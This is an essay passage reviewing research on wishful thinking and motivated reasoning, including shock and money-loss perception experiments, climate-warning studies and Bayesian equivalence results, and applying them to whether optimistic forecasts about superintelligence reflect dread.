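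Some theories of wishful thinking assume that clear evidence makes it harder to fool oneself. They predict that people will judge an outcome less likely if they dread it. This effect should be larger when the evidence is vague or the outcome is worse, and smaller when accuracy pays well.

In the shock experiment, 60 volunteers at a laboratory in Amsterdam each wore an electrode on one wrist. The researchers adjusted the current until each person rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10. A striped patch then flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the volunteer had to say whether it tilted left or right. The dangerous tilt was left in some blocks of trials and right in others. It was followed by a shock within eight seconds one time in three, while the safe tilt was never followed by a shock. The volunteer's answer had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn money, so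 volunteers did best by reporting what they saw.

A volunteer who wants to believe that no shock is coming will tend to see the safe tilt, so she will be right more often when the pattern's tilt is safe than when it is dangerous. Engelmann's team measured wishful thinking as the gap between these two accuracy rates. In the shock experiment, volunteers got 72.3% of the safe patterns right and 68.6% of the dangerous ones, a gap of about 4 percentage points. They also stated their confidence in each answer, and on average they put the chance that they had just seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

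The other experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Task | People | Threat | Gap in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch, in the laboratory | 60 | Electric shock | 4 |
| One tilted patch, online | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| Eight tilted patches in a row | 426 | Losing £1 | 4 |
| 100 dots, mostly red or mostly blue | 407 | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
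| One tilted patch, losses compared with gains | 600 | Losing £0.50 | 14 for losses, −5 for gains |

Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. Treating these shares as probabilities gives a rough value for λL. The odds of a right answer were 3.57 to 1 for safe patterns and 2.31 to 1 for dangerous ones. Dread raised the odds for safe patterns and lowered them for dangerous ones, so the ratio between the two includes its effect twice. Taking the square root gives a multiplier of about 0.8, or a λL of about 0.2. An honest forecast of 30% would become 26%. The effect is real but much weaker than in the worked example above, where λL was 1 or 2.

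The researchers decided which pattern was dangerous and kept switching it, so a general liking for left tilts or red dots can't explain the gap. They also checked two other explanations. One was that some people believed saying "safe" would prevent the loss. But the 81% who later answered a question about this correctly had a gap of 8.3 points, against 9.7 for the rest, and that difference could be chance. The other was that fear made people careless. If so, they should have done clearly better in rounds with no threat than they did on average under threat. They did almost equally well in the dot experiment, and only 2.7 points better without a threat in the single-patch experiment. Carelessness should also have done the most damage on easy patterns, where people could be surest they had seen a dangerous one, but the gap was larger on hard patterns.

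People differed a good deal. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some leaned towards seeing danger. These differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's gaps in the two halves of the trials. People who felt more anxious about losing money had somewhat larger gaps, while those who said they expect the worst to avoid disappointment (defensive pessimism) had somewhat smaller ones. Both links were weak, and became clear only when the researchers left out people who had found the instructions hard to follow. The programmer could be someone whom dread makes more pessimistic.

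### Vague evidence, better pay and bigger losses

Vague evidence made wishful thinking worse in each of the first four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points when the tilt was easy or moderately hard to see. It was about 8 points for the hardest patterns, and was statistically significant only for those.

Larger prizes for accuracy didn't make people more accurate or measurably reduce their wishful thinking. The researchers raised the prize from €1 to €20 in the shock experiment, from £0.10 to £8 for the single patch online, and from £0.05 to £10 for the eight patches. People offered more money said they concentrated harder, and they took longer to answer. In the experiment with the largest gap, bias cost each person about £0.87 in expected winnings, roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they were working.

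The dot experiment was different because people could put extra effort to good use. They had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the dots were red or blue, and could count them. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes did and 53% never did. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed very little wishful thinking, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced wishful thinking. The money seems to have helped by getting people to collect better evidence, rather than by making them more honest with themselves about the evidence they already had.

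This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that high stakes will keep forecasters honest about superintelligence. Although an astronomer can calculate how much an AI would give up by sparing the Sun, nobody knows what to measure to find out whether it would care, so a forecaster could try very hard and still have no way to make the evidence clearer.

Only the online single-patch experiment tested whether a worse outcome produces a larger distortion. The possible loss was £0.10 in one part and £5 in another. The larger loss raised participants' average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. But the gap in accuracy grew by only about 2.7 points, which could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 6 points.

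The model fits the results very poorly if badness is measured in pounds, since a loss fifty times larger should have made people almost unable to see the dangerous pattern. It fits better if badness is measured in anxiety, which rose only moderately and so should have produced only about a small increase in wishful thinking. But the results are also compatible with no increase at all. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the vagueness of the evidence, and cannot do so beyond it.

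In that case, a person might deceive themselves as much as the evidence allows just to avoid worrying about ten pence, and dread of a horrific universe would add nothing. Someone who accuses optimists of motivated reasoning could still say that evidence about superintelligence is very vague and leaves plenty of room for self-deception, but could no longer say that optimists are especially biased because the alternative is so horrible.

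The last experiment compared losses with gains. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8. The people facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points the other way, as though slightly pessimistic.

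Some of that pessimism may have been insurance, since a person who correctly answers "no gain" might at least win the prize for accuracy. The pessimism was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among people who described themselves as risk-takers, who have less use for insurance. Either way, hope didn't produce the bias that dread did. An optimist drawn to the prospect of cured diseases and endless leisure may therefore be less prone to wishful thinking than one who is terrified of extinction. Because the two groups faced the same sums of money, framing could also matter. Someone who thinks of the benign future as something humanity already has and could lose may be more biased than someone who thinks of it as something to gain.

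### Dire warnings about the climate

Climate change is closer to losing the world than losing £5 is, and Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer used it for the two experiments in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They suspected that frightening messages clash with just-world belief, the belief that the world is fair and orderly. In such a world, innocent children wouldn't suffer because of the fossil fuels their grandparents burned. Someone with a strong just-world belief who is told that children will suffer this way might protect the belief by deciding that the threat isn't real.

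*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students first rated their belief in a just world by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." They then read a news article about global warming. Every version opened with the same findings from the United Nations climate panel, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions such as new technology. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical that global warming was happening, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Students with that strong belief who read about solutions became less sceptical.

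In the other experiment, researchers recruited 45 volunteers online and had some of them unscramble sentences about justice prevailing, to put them in a just-world frame of mind. Everyone then watched videos in which a train rushes towards a small girl and anxious children imitate a ticking clock. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the comparison group, and 21% less willing to reduce their own emissions.

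Accounts differ on which sentences the comparison group unscrambled. According to Kaplan, the group's sentences were about justice often failing. According to Jarrett (2011), *Apocalyptic climate change warnings can be counter-productive*, they had nothing to do with justice. If Kaplan is right, the reminder of injustice may have made the comparison group less sceptical, and the just-world sentences may have done nothing. Because everyone watched the frightening videos, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of fright alone.

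With 45 people there were only 22 or 23 in each group, enough to detect a very large effect reliably but not a moderate one. Small studies that report a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it. Ten years later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and their coauthors called the original studies underpowered and said that their influential results needed to be reassessed. The abstract proposes several replications with 6,860 people in total but gives no results, so it neither confirms nor refutes the effect.

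Later work on climate messages gives some reason to doubt effects as large as 29%. Feinberg and Willer also contributed to Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Its five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade anyone. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six of the strategies shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. These figures are for climate messages in general rather than dire ones, but they suggest that a short text or video rarely changes people's minds much in any direction.

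*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an even larger study, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Belief in climate change rose most when the researchers made it feel closer to people's own lives. If closer threats are more frightening and fear leads to denial, belief should have fallen. Doom-and-gloom messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other approach, which people in denial would be unlikely to do. However, most of the effects were small and occurred mainly among people who weren't sceptical to begin with. A minority with strong just-world belief could still react the way Feinberg and Willer described.

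Even if the effect is real, it supports only part of the charge. The proposed motive is protecting a belief that the world is fair, which Yudkowsky and other deep atheists don't hold, and plenty of optimists about AI may not either. The contrast between the article's two endings may be more useful. In the original result, people accepted a horror more readily when the article ended with a solution than when it didn't. If that carries over to AI, an engineer who thinks she knows how to make a superintelligence safe has less need to deny the danger than someone who sees no way out.

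### Little wishful thinking about wanted outcomes

Engelmann and colleagues contrast their results with earlier laboratory studies, which had mostly failed to find wishful thinking. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl found that people were biased toward predicting the outcomes they wanted, but found no such bias when people stated a probability or how confident they were. A football fan, for example, may predict that her team will win but put its chances at 40%. This distinction matters for AI forecasts because they are usually probabilities.

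Economists got similarly mixed results in experiments with money. Mayraz found wishful thinking in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found pessimism when they repeated the work. Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. Barron gave people information about their chances of winning a prize and found no difference in how they treated good and bad news.

Nearly all these studies offered people something to gain. Engelmann's team think this explains the difference, and their experiment comparing losses with gains supports that explanation. But it is a single experiment by the same team, with one kind of task.

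Another line of research did study things people dread, such as serious illness. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues reported that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In such studies, researchers ask people how likely they are to suffer some misfortune, tell them the average risk, and then ask again. People seem to move further towards the average when it is lower than their first estimate, which counts as good news, than when it is higher, which counts as bad news.

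Critics including Shah and colleagues in 2016 and Burton and colleagues in 2022 replied that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce the same pattern. For example, a healthy young woman may be right to think that her odds of some disease are half the average odds. If she believes the average risk is 10%, she will put her own at about 5%. When she learns that the average is really 20%, she should raise her own estimate to 11%, which is a move of 6 points in response to a figure 15 points above her estimate.

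Suppose instead that she had believed the average was 50%. She would have put her own risk at 33%, and on learning the true average she should lower it to 11%. This time she moves 22 points in response to a figure only 13 points below her estimate. A researcher would conclude that she accepts good news and resists bad news, although she did the arithmetic correctly and her wishes played no part. A group of volunteers who really are at lower risk than average, as students often are, could therefore look biased without being so.

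Burton and colleagues also found this kind of asymmetry for neutral life events. That is strong evidence that the method alone can produce apparent optimism, but it doesn't rule out real optimism about cancer. The experiment with tilted patches avoids this problem because the researchers choose which pattern is dangerous, regardless of the volunteer's health or habits.

Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, applied the updating method to a shared threat. For each of 20 possible consequences of climate change, 109 people in Germany estimated how likely it was, saw the current scientific projection, and could then revise their estimate. About 43% responded more to good news than to bad and 48% did the opposite, a difference that could be due to chance, so the group showed no optimistic bias. The problem with personal risk doesn't arise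 here, because the estimate and the projection concern the same event, and that may be why the bias disappeared.

Another possible reason is that people tend to be optimistic about their own future but less so about global problems, as research cited by Kube and colleagues found. If that holds in general, it counts against the charge of motivated reasoning, since human extinction is a global problem. But extinction is also a personal threat to anyone who expects to be alive when it happens, and nobody has tested how people respond to a threat that is both. The same paper has some evidence of a bias in certain people. In a second study, with 407 people, those who gave more weight to good climate news reported doing less for the environment four weeks later. They may have been playing down the threat, though people who care less about the environment might also find good news about it easier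 to accept.

### From an electric shock to the fate of the universe

Dread could bias forecasts about AI more than it biases judgements of tilted patches, because the two situations differ in several ways. For example, someone who expects superintelligence may worry for decades, rather than the eight seconds a volunteer spends waiting for a shock.

Evidence about a future superintelligence is far more ambiguous than a striped pattern, and ambiguity increased wishful thinking in three tasks. The volunteers in the shock experiment also learned their average score after every 18 trials, while nobody can score a forecast about superintelligence until it arrives. A forecaster who finds a belief comforting can enjoy that comfort until then, so she has more to gain from holding it.

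The programmer also has more ways of fooling herself than a volunteer, who could only misread the image in front of her. The programmer could choose which essays to read, which friends to consult and when to stop looking for objections. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal illness, are optimistic before testing and reluctant to find out for certain. This looks like a real-life example of wishful thinking, but as Engelmann and colleagues point out, no one assigned these people their motives at random, so it isn't clear whether their optimism comes from a wish to avoid anxiety.

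Other differences point the opposite way. An electrode on the wrist is hard to forget, but most people can go for weeks without thinking about the end of humanity, and if they feel no anxiety about it, they have none to relieve. Even someone who does think about it may not feel that losing eight billion lives is much worse than losing one billion, since people's intuitions respond poorly to scale. A horrific universe could therefore produce only an ordinary amount of dread.

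Forecasters also have time to think, whereas the patch appeared for less than a sixth of a second. Engelmann's team suspect that self-deception is closer to an automatic reaction than a calculation. Someone who writes out an argument for a kind superintelligence can return to it on a calmer day, or show it to a critic who doesn't share her fear. This should help more when the critic can point to a definite mistake than when the argument rests on a judgement that neither of them can check.

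Volunteers in the study by Engelmann and colleagues could do nothing to prevent the shock, but some people who worry about AI believe they can reduce the danger, and they need to see it clearly to do so. The researchers leave open whether wishful thinking shrinks when people can pay to avert the outcome, and whether a longer wait changes it.

Very little evidence links the laboratory measure directly to beliefs about large questions. The 2022 working paper of the same title, by Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, compared people's wishful thinking in the tasks with some of their other beliefs. There was only suggestive evidence that those who showed more of it were more likely to believe in an afterlife, and they were no more or less worried about climate change. If dread of a global disaster distorted beliefs in the same way as dread of a small loss, they might be expected to worry less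 about the climate. But worry is only a rough guide to what someone believes will happen, and a person who intensely dreads a disaster may worry about it even while underestimating its likelihood.

For dread to cut an optimist's odds of a horrific universe to a seventh of what they would otherwise be, λL would have to be about 2, roughly nine times the average in the first four of these experiments. Vaguer evidence and years of worry might conceivably raise λL that much. A worse outcome might too, but when the researchers made the loss fifty times larger, they couldn't show that wishful thinking had increased.

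## Telling a wish from a different starting belief

In the experiments with tilted patches, researchers could measure people's bias because they knew which way each patch tilted. Nobody knows whether superintelligent AI will be kind, so bias in these forecasts can't be measured that way. When an optimist puts the chance of a benign future at 80%, a critic has only that number and the optimist's reasons for it, and someone whose wishes played no part could have given the same number.

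Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, read the same research on how AI systems treat weaker ones. The correct Bayes factor for this research is 2 in favour of a benign future. Ann starts at even odds, but she treats the research as worth a factor of 4 because she dreads the alternative. Ben starts at 2 to 1 and uses the correct factor of 2.

Ann: 1 × 4 = 4

Ben: 2 × 2 = 4

Both end at odds of 4 to 1 and report 80%. Without the dread, Ann would have reported 67%.

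If dread doubles Ann's odds only once, however much she reads, the critic can't detect its effect from her next forecast. Suppose discouraging research then appears that multiplies each person's odds by one quarter. Ann and Ben both drop to even odds, and they will go on agreeing for as long as they read the same things.

### Little's equivalence result

Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, shows in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) that Ann and Ben are not a special case. His result applies when researchers don't know people's priors (what they believed before seeing the evidence) and have only a rough sign of what those people want, such as which party they support. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* explains that every motivated reasoner then has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imagined person with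 different priors and no motive who would report exactly the same beliefs.

Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, a draft note, uses the trade-off between comfort and accuracy described earlier, with relative entropy as the cost. A wish therefore multiplies a person's odds by a fixed number, m, which is larger the more she prefers to believe in a benign future. Her odds of that future are

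old odds × Bayes factor × m

For Ann, m is 2. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference,

old odds × Bayes factor × m = (old odds × m) × Bayes factor

The right-hand side describes Ben, who has no wish and started at m times the old odds. His odds match Ann's whatever the Bayes factor is.

Little (2021) concludes in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, in the paper's model, comparing how different groups respond to information cannot reveal motivated reasoning. Showing that an unbiased person could have responded the same way also isn't meaningful evidence that no motive was at work, so Ann can't rule out motivated reasoning by writing down a starting belief that leads to 80%.

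The most important assumption behind this result is that m stays fixed. Suppose Ann instead doubles the weight of every encouraging study she reads. After two studies, each worth a factor of 2, she is at 16 to 1 and Ben is at 8 to 1. After five, she is at 1,024 to 1 and he is at 64 to 1, so no single starting belief can match her odds after every study. The result also depends on the form of the cost. In the model that Engelmann and colleagues tested, a wish lowers the feared probability by a certain number of percentage points, and no fixed change in starting odds does that for every possible piece of evidence.

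A critic would still have trouble catching the Ann who doubles everything. He would need to know that each study was really worth 2, because someone who honestly thought it was worth 4 would change her beliefs just as Ann did. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) makes this point about politics. Researchers who know what a person believed before and after reading something can't tell whether she updated correctly unless they also know how strong the evidence was. They can calculate that for a record of coin tosses, but not for an essay about whether language models absorb human decency.

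### Signs of bias that honest people also show

Some behaviour that looks like wishful thinking can be a reasonable result of people's prior beliefs. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge in which people with strong political beliefs and a lot of knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their own side, and used most of the extra time to attack them. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual motion machine will also, rightly, spend her time looking for the mistake.

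Distrust of an unwelcome source is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from a different starting belief without any error in reasoning. Consider two readers of a laboratory's report that its AI would disregard human wishes. Both start with a 50% chance that the laboratory is careful, and assume that a careful laboratory gets the answer right 90% of the time and a careless one 50%. An optimist who had thought the AI was 90% likely to be kind should lower the chance that the laboratory is careful to 26%. A pessimist who had thought the AI was 10% likely to be kind should raise that chance to 62%.

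*Reasoning about climate change* treats accounting for prior beliefs as essential when testing for politically motivated reasoning. It cites research in which a supposed link between people's cognitive sophistication and the strength of their partisan bias disappeared once researchers controlled for what people already believed about the climate. More reflective people relied more on their prior beliefs when they judged new information, which can be sensible.

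Controlling for priors can also hide a motive, because dread may have shaped the priors. If Ben's prior of 2 to 1 came from years of wishful reading, a researcher who records it just before he judges a new study will find nothing wrong with his reasoning.

### Assigning the motive or measuring it

Random assignment avoids the problem of unknown priors. If a coin toss decides who gets a reason to want a particular answer, the two groups should start with about the same mix of beliefs, so any reliable difference between their answers must be an effect of the assignment. In the experiments with shocks and lost money, researchers randomly chose which pattern was dangerous. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars of politics now mostly agree that a test must manipulate the motive, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

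*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* picks out three studies as stronger evidence than most. The first used cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. A volunteer sees a vowel, a consonant, an odd number and an even number, and must test the rule that every vowel has an odd number on its back. She should turn over the vowel and the even number, because a vowel behind the even number would break the rule. The essay cites a meta-analysis of 228 experiments in which only about a quarter of people chose the card needed to check for such an exception.

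Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people rules they had reason to dislike. According to the essay, about 50% looked properly for disconfirming evidence when it could refute a sign that they might die early or a negative stereotype about them, compared with about 15% otherwise. The researchers had misled the volunteers about the threat of an early death, so that fear didn't simply reflect what each person already knew about their health.

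The stereotype version is less convincing because members of a group usually know plenty of people who don't fit the stereotype, which gives them an honest reason to doubt the rule and look for exceptions. In both versions, the experiment measured where people looked, not what probability they settled on. The people with a motive also solved the puzzle better. A frightened optimist might likewise search arguments for extinction thoroughly and find real mistakes, while leaving the arguments for a kind superintelligence unexamined.

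Celniker and Ditto's *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024) measured people's preferences and prior beliefs separately. Participants judged the methods of scientific studies, and the researchers compared ratings from people who knew the results with ratings from people who didn't. According to the essay, people rated the methods much lower when the results conflicted with their politics and beliefs. That drop alone does little to prove motivated reasoning, since prior beliefs can also give someone good reason to doubt a study, as they did for the optimist with the laboratory report. But preferences still had an effect after the researchers accounted for people's stated prior beliefs.

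Measured preferences are still weaker evidence than assigned ones. A person who ticks 6 on a seven-point scale could be 75% sure or 95% sure. If, among people who tick 6, those who badly want the claim to be true also tend to be surer of it, a researcher will attribute to their wishes an effect that comes from their prior beliefs. Asking for exact probabilities would reduce this problem, though people may not know their own beliefs that precisely.

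The third study, by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), examined partisan bias in judgements of misinformation by creating new partisan groups. Volunteers took a personality test. The researchers then told them, at random and falsely, that their personality matched some national character, and assigned them to a group such as "team France". The essay reports small but highly significant effects. It describes this as impressive because the motive was so slight, and a person who joined team France a few minutes ago has no long history of reading French newspapers to explain her answers.

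Even this result may not show wishful thinking. A volunteer who thinks well of herself and learns that the French are like her has some reason to think better of the French, so the false test result could change her beliefs directly, without any wish. Researchers could check by telling some volunteers about the resemblance and putting them on a different team. Team spirit is also very different from dread. Thaler (2020), in *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning*, notes that earlier evidence of rosy beliefs came from domains such as intelligence, generosity towards others and politics, where the pleasant belief also flatters the person who holds it. The belief that a superintelligence will be kind does little to flatter the people who hold it.

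The essay's author, who worked on biases in intelligence analysis before turning to AI alignment, calls the direct evidence "pretty limited" but concludes that motives probably cause a good part of what psychologists call confirmation bias. The author admits that this conclusion relies partly on a theory of how the brain learns from reward. That seems a fair reading of three studies in which people did not forecast anything.

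### Messages that carry no information, and the order of reading

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler describes another way to separate wishes from priors. He first asks a volunteer for a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose she picks 40 crimes per thousand people for some city. She then gets a message, from a source of unknown reliability, that the true figure is higher. Because she thought "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, the message gives her no reason to trust or distrust its source. If she trusts the source more when the message is what she would like to hear, her prior can't explain the difference.

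Little and Nunnari report that Thaler's volunteers tended to trust the messages they wanted to be true. The method also rules out some biases unrelated to wishes, such as confirmation bias, because the messages neither support nor contradict the volunteer's own estimate. Its weakness is that few real messages are this simple. A published essay, for example, would not state only that the chance of a benign future is above the reader's own estimate.

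To use more natural information, Little and Nunnari changed the order in which people received it. A person who reasons correctly should reach the same belief whether she reads the good news or the bad news first. But if she learns early which answer she wants, that wish can influence how she reads everything after that.

In their first experiment, people read about American ballot propositions, the policy questions that voters decide directly. The researchers varied which party seemed to support each proposition, and whether people learned this before or after reading reasons for or against it. Support from their own party influenced people's voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. The party's support mattered no more when people learned of it before the reasons, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. The party's influence,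 which many observers would call bias, may simply have come from the volunteers' belief that their party tends to back good policies.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, the people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than the people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how people took in the information, though tests of what they remembered gave no clear result.

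This points to a rival explanation for some optimism about AI. A researcher who agrees to defend the hopeful side in a public debate, and spends a month reading to prepare, may become more hopeful even if the thought of extinction never worried her. The same could happen to the person preparing the other side. A critic who finds biased reading in either of them still has to show that dread caused it.

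### An experiment on AI forecasts

A direct test for motivated reasoning would give everyone the same evidence about how an AI would behave and randomly vary only how terrible the bad outcome is. This is hard to do because the severity of an outcome is often evidence about how likely it is. If one group estimates the chance that an AI will cause a power cut and another the chance that it will kill everyone, the second group should usually give a lower number even without wishful thinking. Killing everyone would take a more powerful AI with stranger goals, and an AI that cares about humans even slightly will hold back more when the harm is greater.

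One solution is to keep the AI ignorant of the stakes. Volunteers could read about a superintelligence that has found a sealed machine. People ask it to leave the machine switched off, and it has granted 12 of 20 similar requests in the past. Neither the AI nor the people asking know what the machine does, but the volunteers are told. In one version the machine dims the streetlights for an evening, and in the other it kills everyone on Earth. Each volunteer then estimates the probability that the AI will switch the machine on. Because the AI's knowledge and record are the same in both versions, the average estimates should be the same unless the horror of the outcome affects them.

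The researchers should also ask how anxious the story made people. They could tell half the volunteers what the machine does before showing them the AI's record, and tell the other half afterwards. If horror lowers the estimates only among those told beforehand, it probably affects how they read the record. If it lowers both groups' estimates equally, it may act on the final answer, as the fixed multiplier m does in Little's model.

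Paying people for accuracy creates a problem of its own. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that when people have a stake in an outcome, their answers may not show what they believe, and that this could distort measurements of motivated beliefs. For example, many experiments reduce a volunteer's prize by the square of her error. If money would be worth only k times as much to her after the bad outcome, her most profitable answer is

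reported odds of the bad outcome = honest odds × k

With k at one half, a volunteer who believes the chance is 30% should report 18%. Her answer is the same as if dread had halved her odds, even though she hasn't deceived herself. A prize is worth nothing after extinction, so for a real forecast of extinction her best answer would be zero. Researchers can avoid this by running the sealed-machine story as a computer simulation and paying real money according to what the simulated AI does. But volunteers may feel very little dread, because nobody dies in a simulation.

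The number of volunteers a study needs depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. The average bias in the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues would lower a forecast of 30% to about 26%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study needs roughly 610 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference. A much stronger bias, which lowered the forecast from 30% to 5%, should show up with about 16 people in each version.

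Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Engelmann's team made a possible loss fifty times larger. The climate-message studies varied how alarming an article was, but the hopeful version also described solutions, so its readers got different evidence.

If volunteers gave lower probabilities when the machine was deadly, that would be good evidence that dread makes people think a bad AI outcome less likely, though it wouldn't show that dread had biased any particular optimist. Higher probabilities in the deadly version would suggest that fear makes danger seem more likely, but volunteers might also exaggerate because a low number for human extinction sounds irresponsible. Paying for accuracy or asking people to answer in private would discourage such exaggeration.

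Equal probabilities would be the hardest result to interpret. If people were no more anxious in the deadly version, the story failed to frighten them and the experiment did not test the effect of dread. If they were more anxious, dread may not affect such forecasts, or people may already deceive themselves as much as the evidence allows even when only streetlights are at stake. A third version, in which the machine does nothing, would help distinguish these two explanations.

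An average could also hide large changes in a few people. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes people who weigh several explanations of the same information from people who pick one, and notes that the same preference may affect the two groups differently. Suppose one explanation of the AI's record implies a 90% chance that it will leave the machine off, and another implies 30%. A volunteer who gives them equal weight will say 60%, and if dread shifts the weights to 55 and 45, she will say 63%. A volunteer who always picks the likelier explanation, and had slightly favored the 30% one, could jump to 90% after the same shift. Researchers would need to look at the full distribution of answers to notice that jump.

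## What a motive proves, and the same charge against pessimists

Suppose a critic overcame all these difficulties and showed that dread had helped push the programmer's estimate up to 90%. Her friend would still have to find out whether the estimate was right, even if he felt he had won the argument, because frightened people believe many true things.

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had taken it at the cost of campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right.

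In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave a common version of the mistake the name Bulverism. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father argued that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realised that he would never need to refute anybody. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and explains how he came to be wrong. In another line, quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says the Bulverist tries to show that he has reasons and the other man only has causes.

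Lewis illustrates the better approach with a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone has to check his sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying the man can't show it. A hidden wish becomes interesting only if the sums are wrong.

This works well for a bank balance, because anyone with the figures can work out the answer. Nobody can calculate whether a superintelligence will be kind, and sometimes a listener has only another person's word. Suppose the man never shows anyone his accounts and just says he is well off. A friend who knows the man is terrified of poverty has good reason not to rely on that claim when deciding whether to lend him money. The friend isn't a Bulverist, because he hasn't concluded that the account is empty.

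### What an endorsement is worth

Somebody's word is good evidence if they would probably have said something else had the claim been false. Take a judge who would endorse a benign future 90% of the time when one is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. A listener who starts at even odds should reason as follows:

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so 1 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 75%

Now suppose that the judge badly wants a benign future, and that this raises the 30% to 70%:

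0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3, so 1 to 1 becomes about 1.3 to 1, or 56%

Her wish removes most of the evidential value of her endorsement, but the listener still ends up slightly above 50%. If she would endorse a benign future 90% of the time regardless of what was coming, the factor would be 1 and he should not change his estimate. Her optimism would be evidence of disaster only if she were more likely to express it when disaster was coming.

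Klement calls a way of forming beliefs "anti-reliable" if it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. His example is teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. He sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is like this. It is unreliable in the way a magic eight-ball is, and an eight-ball still answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. Similarly, in the model of dread set out earlier, bad news still makes a person less hopeful.

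Motives matter more when people argue from the number of believers. An optimist might say that thousands of clever engineers expect AI to turn out well, and that so many would be unlikely to agree unless the belief had some basis. Klement analyses arguments that infer a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. He thinks such arguments can be good, but that a critic can answer them by offering a better explanation, which may be wishful thinking. He compares this to seeing a man in a business suit walk into a shop. It's reasonable to expect him to buy something until one notices his ski mask and pistol.

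Three independent judges whose forecasts each multiply the odds by 3 would take a listener from even odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three wish for the outcome they predict, their forecasts together multiply the odds by only about 2.1, which takes the listener to 68%. That probability would be lower still if the judges had read the same essays and reassured each other. The same reasoning applies to a pessimist's long list of worried experts, if those experts had something to gain by worrying.

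### When the argument is on the table

Besides giving her word, the programmer argued that any mind clever enough to run the world would also see that cruelty is wrong. Once her friend has heard her argument, her endorsement should matter much less to him, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in *Argument Screens Off Authority*.

His illustration is a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is 90% likely to be slippery. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and finding out that it is also night changes nothing, because night made the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and these persuade the experts. A listener who has the arguments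 themselves learns little more from finding out who believes them:

P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Earlier, the programmer's argument deserved a factor of 1.5, which takes a person from even odds to 60%. If her friend then multiplies by 3 because she endorses the argument, he reaches 82% by counting the same argument twice. He would also be wrong to lower his estimate below 60% because she was frightened when she found the argument. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream stopped mattering once there was enough experimental evidence for the structure.

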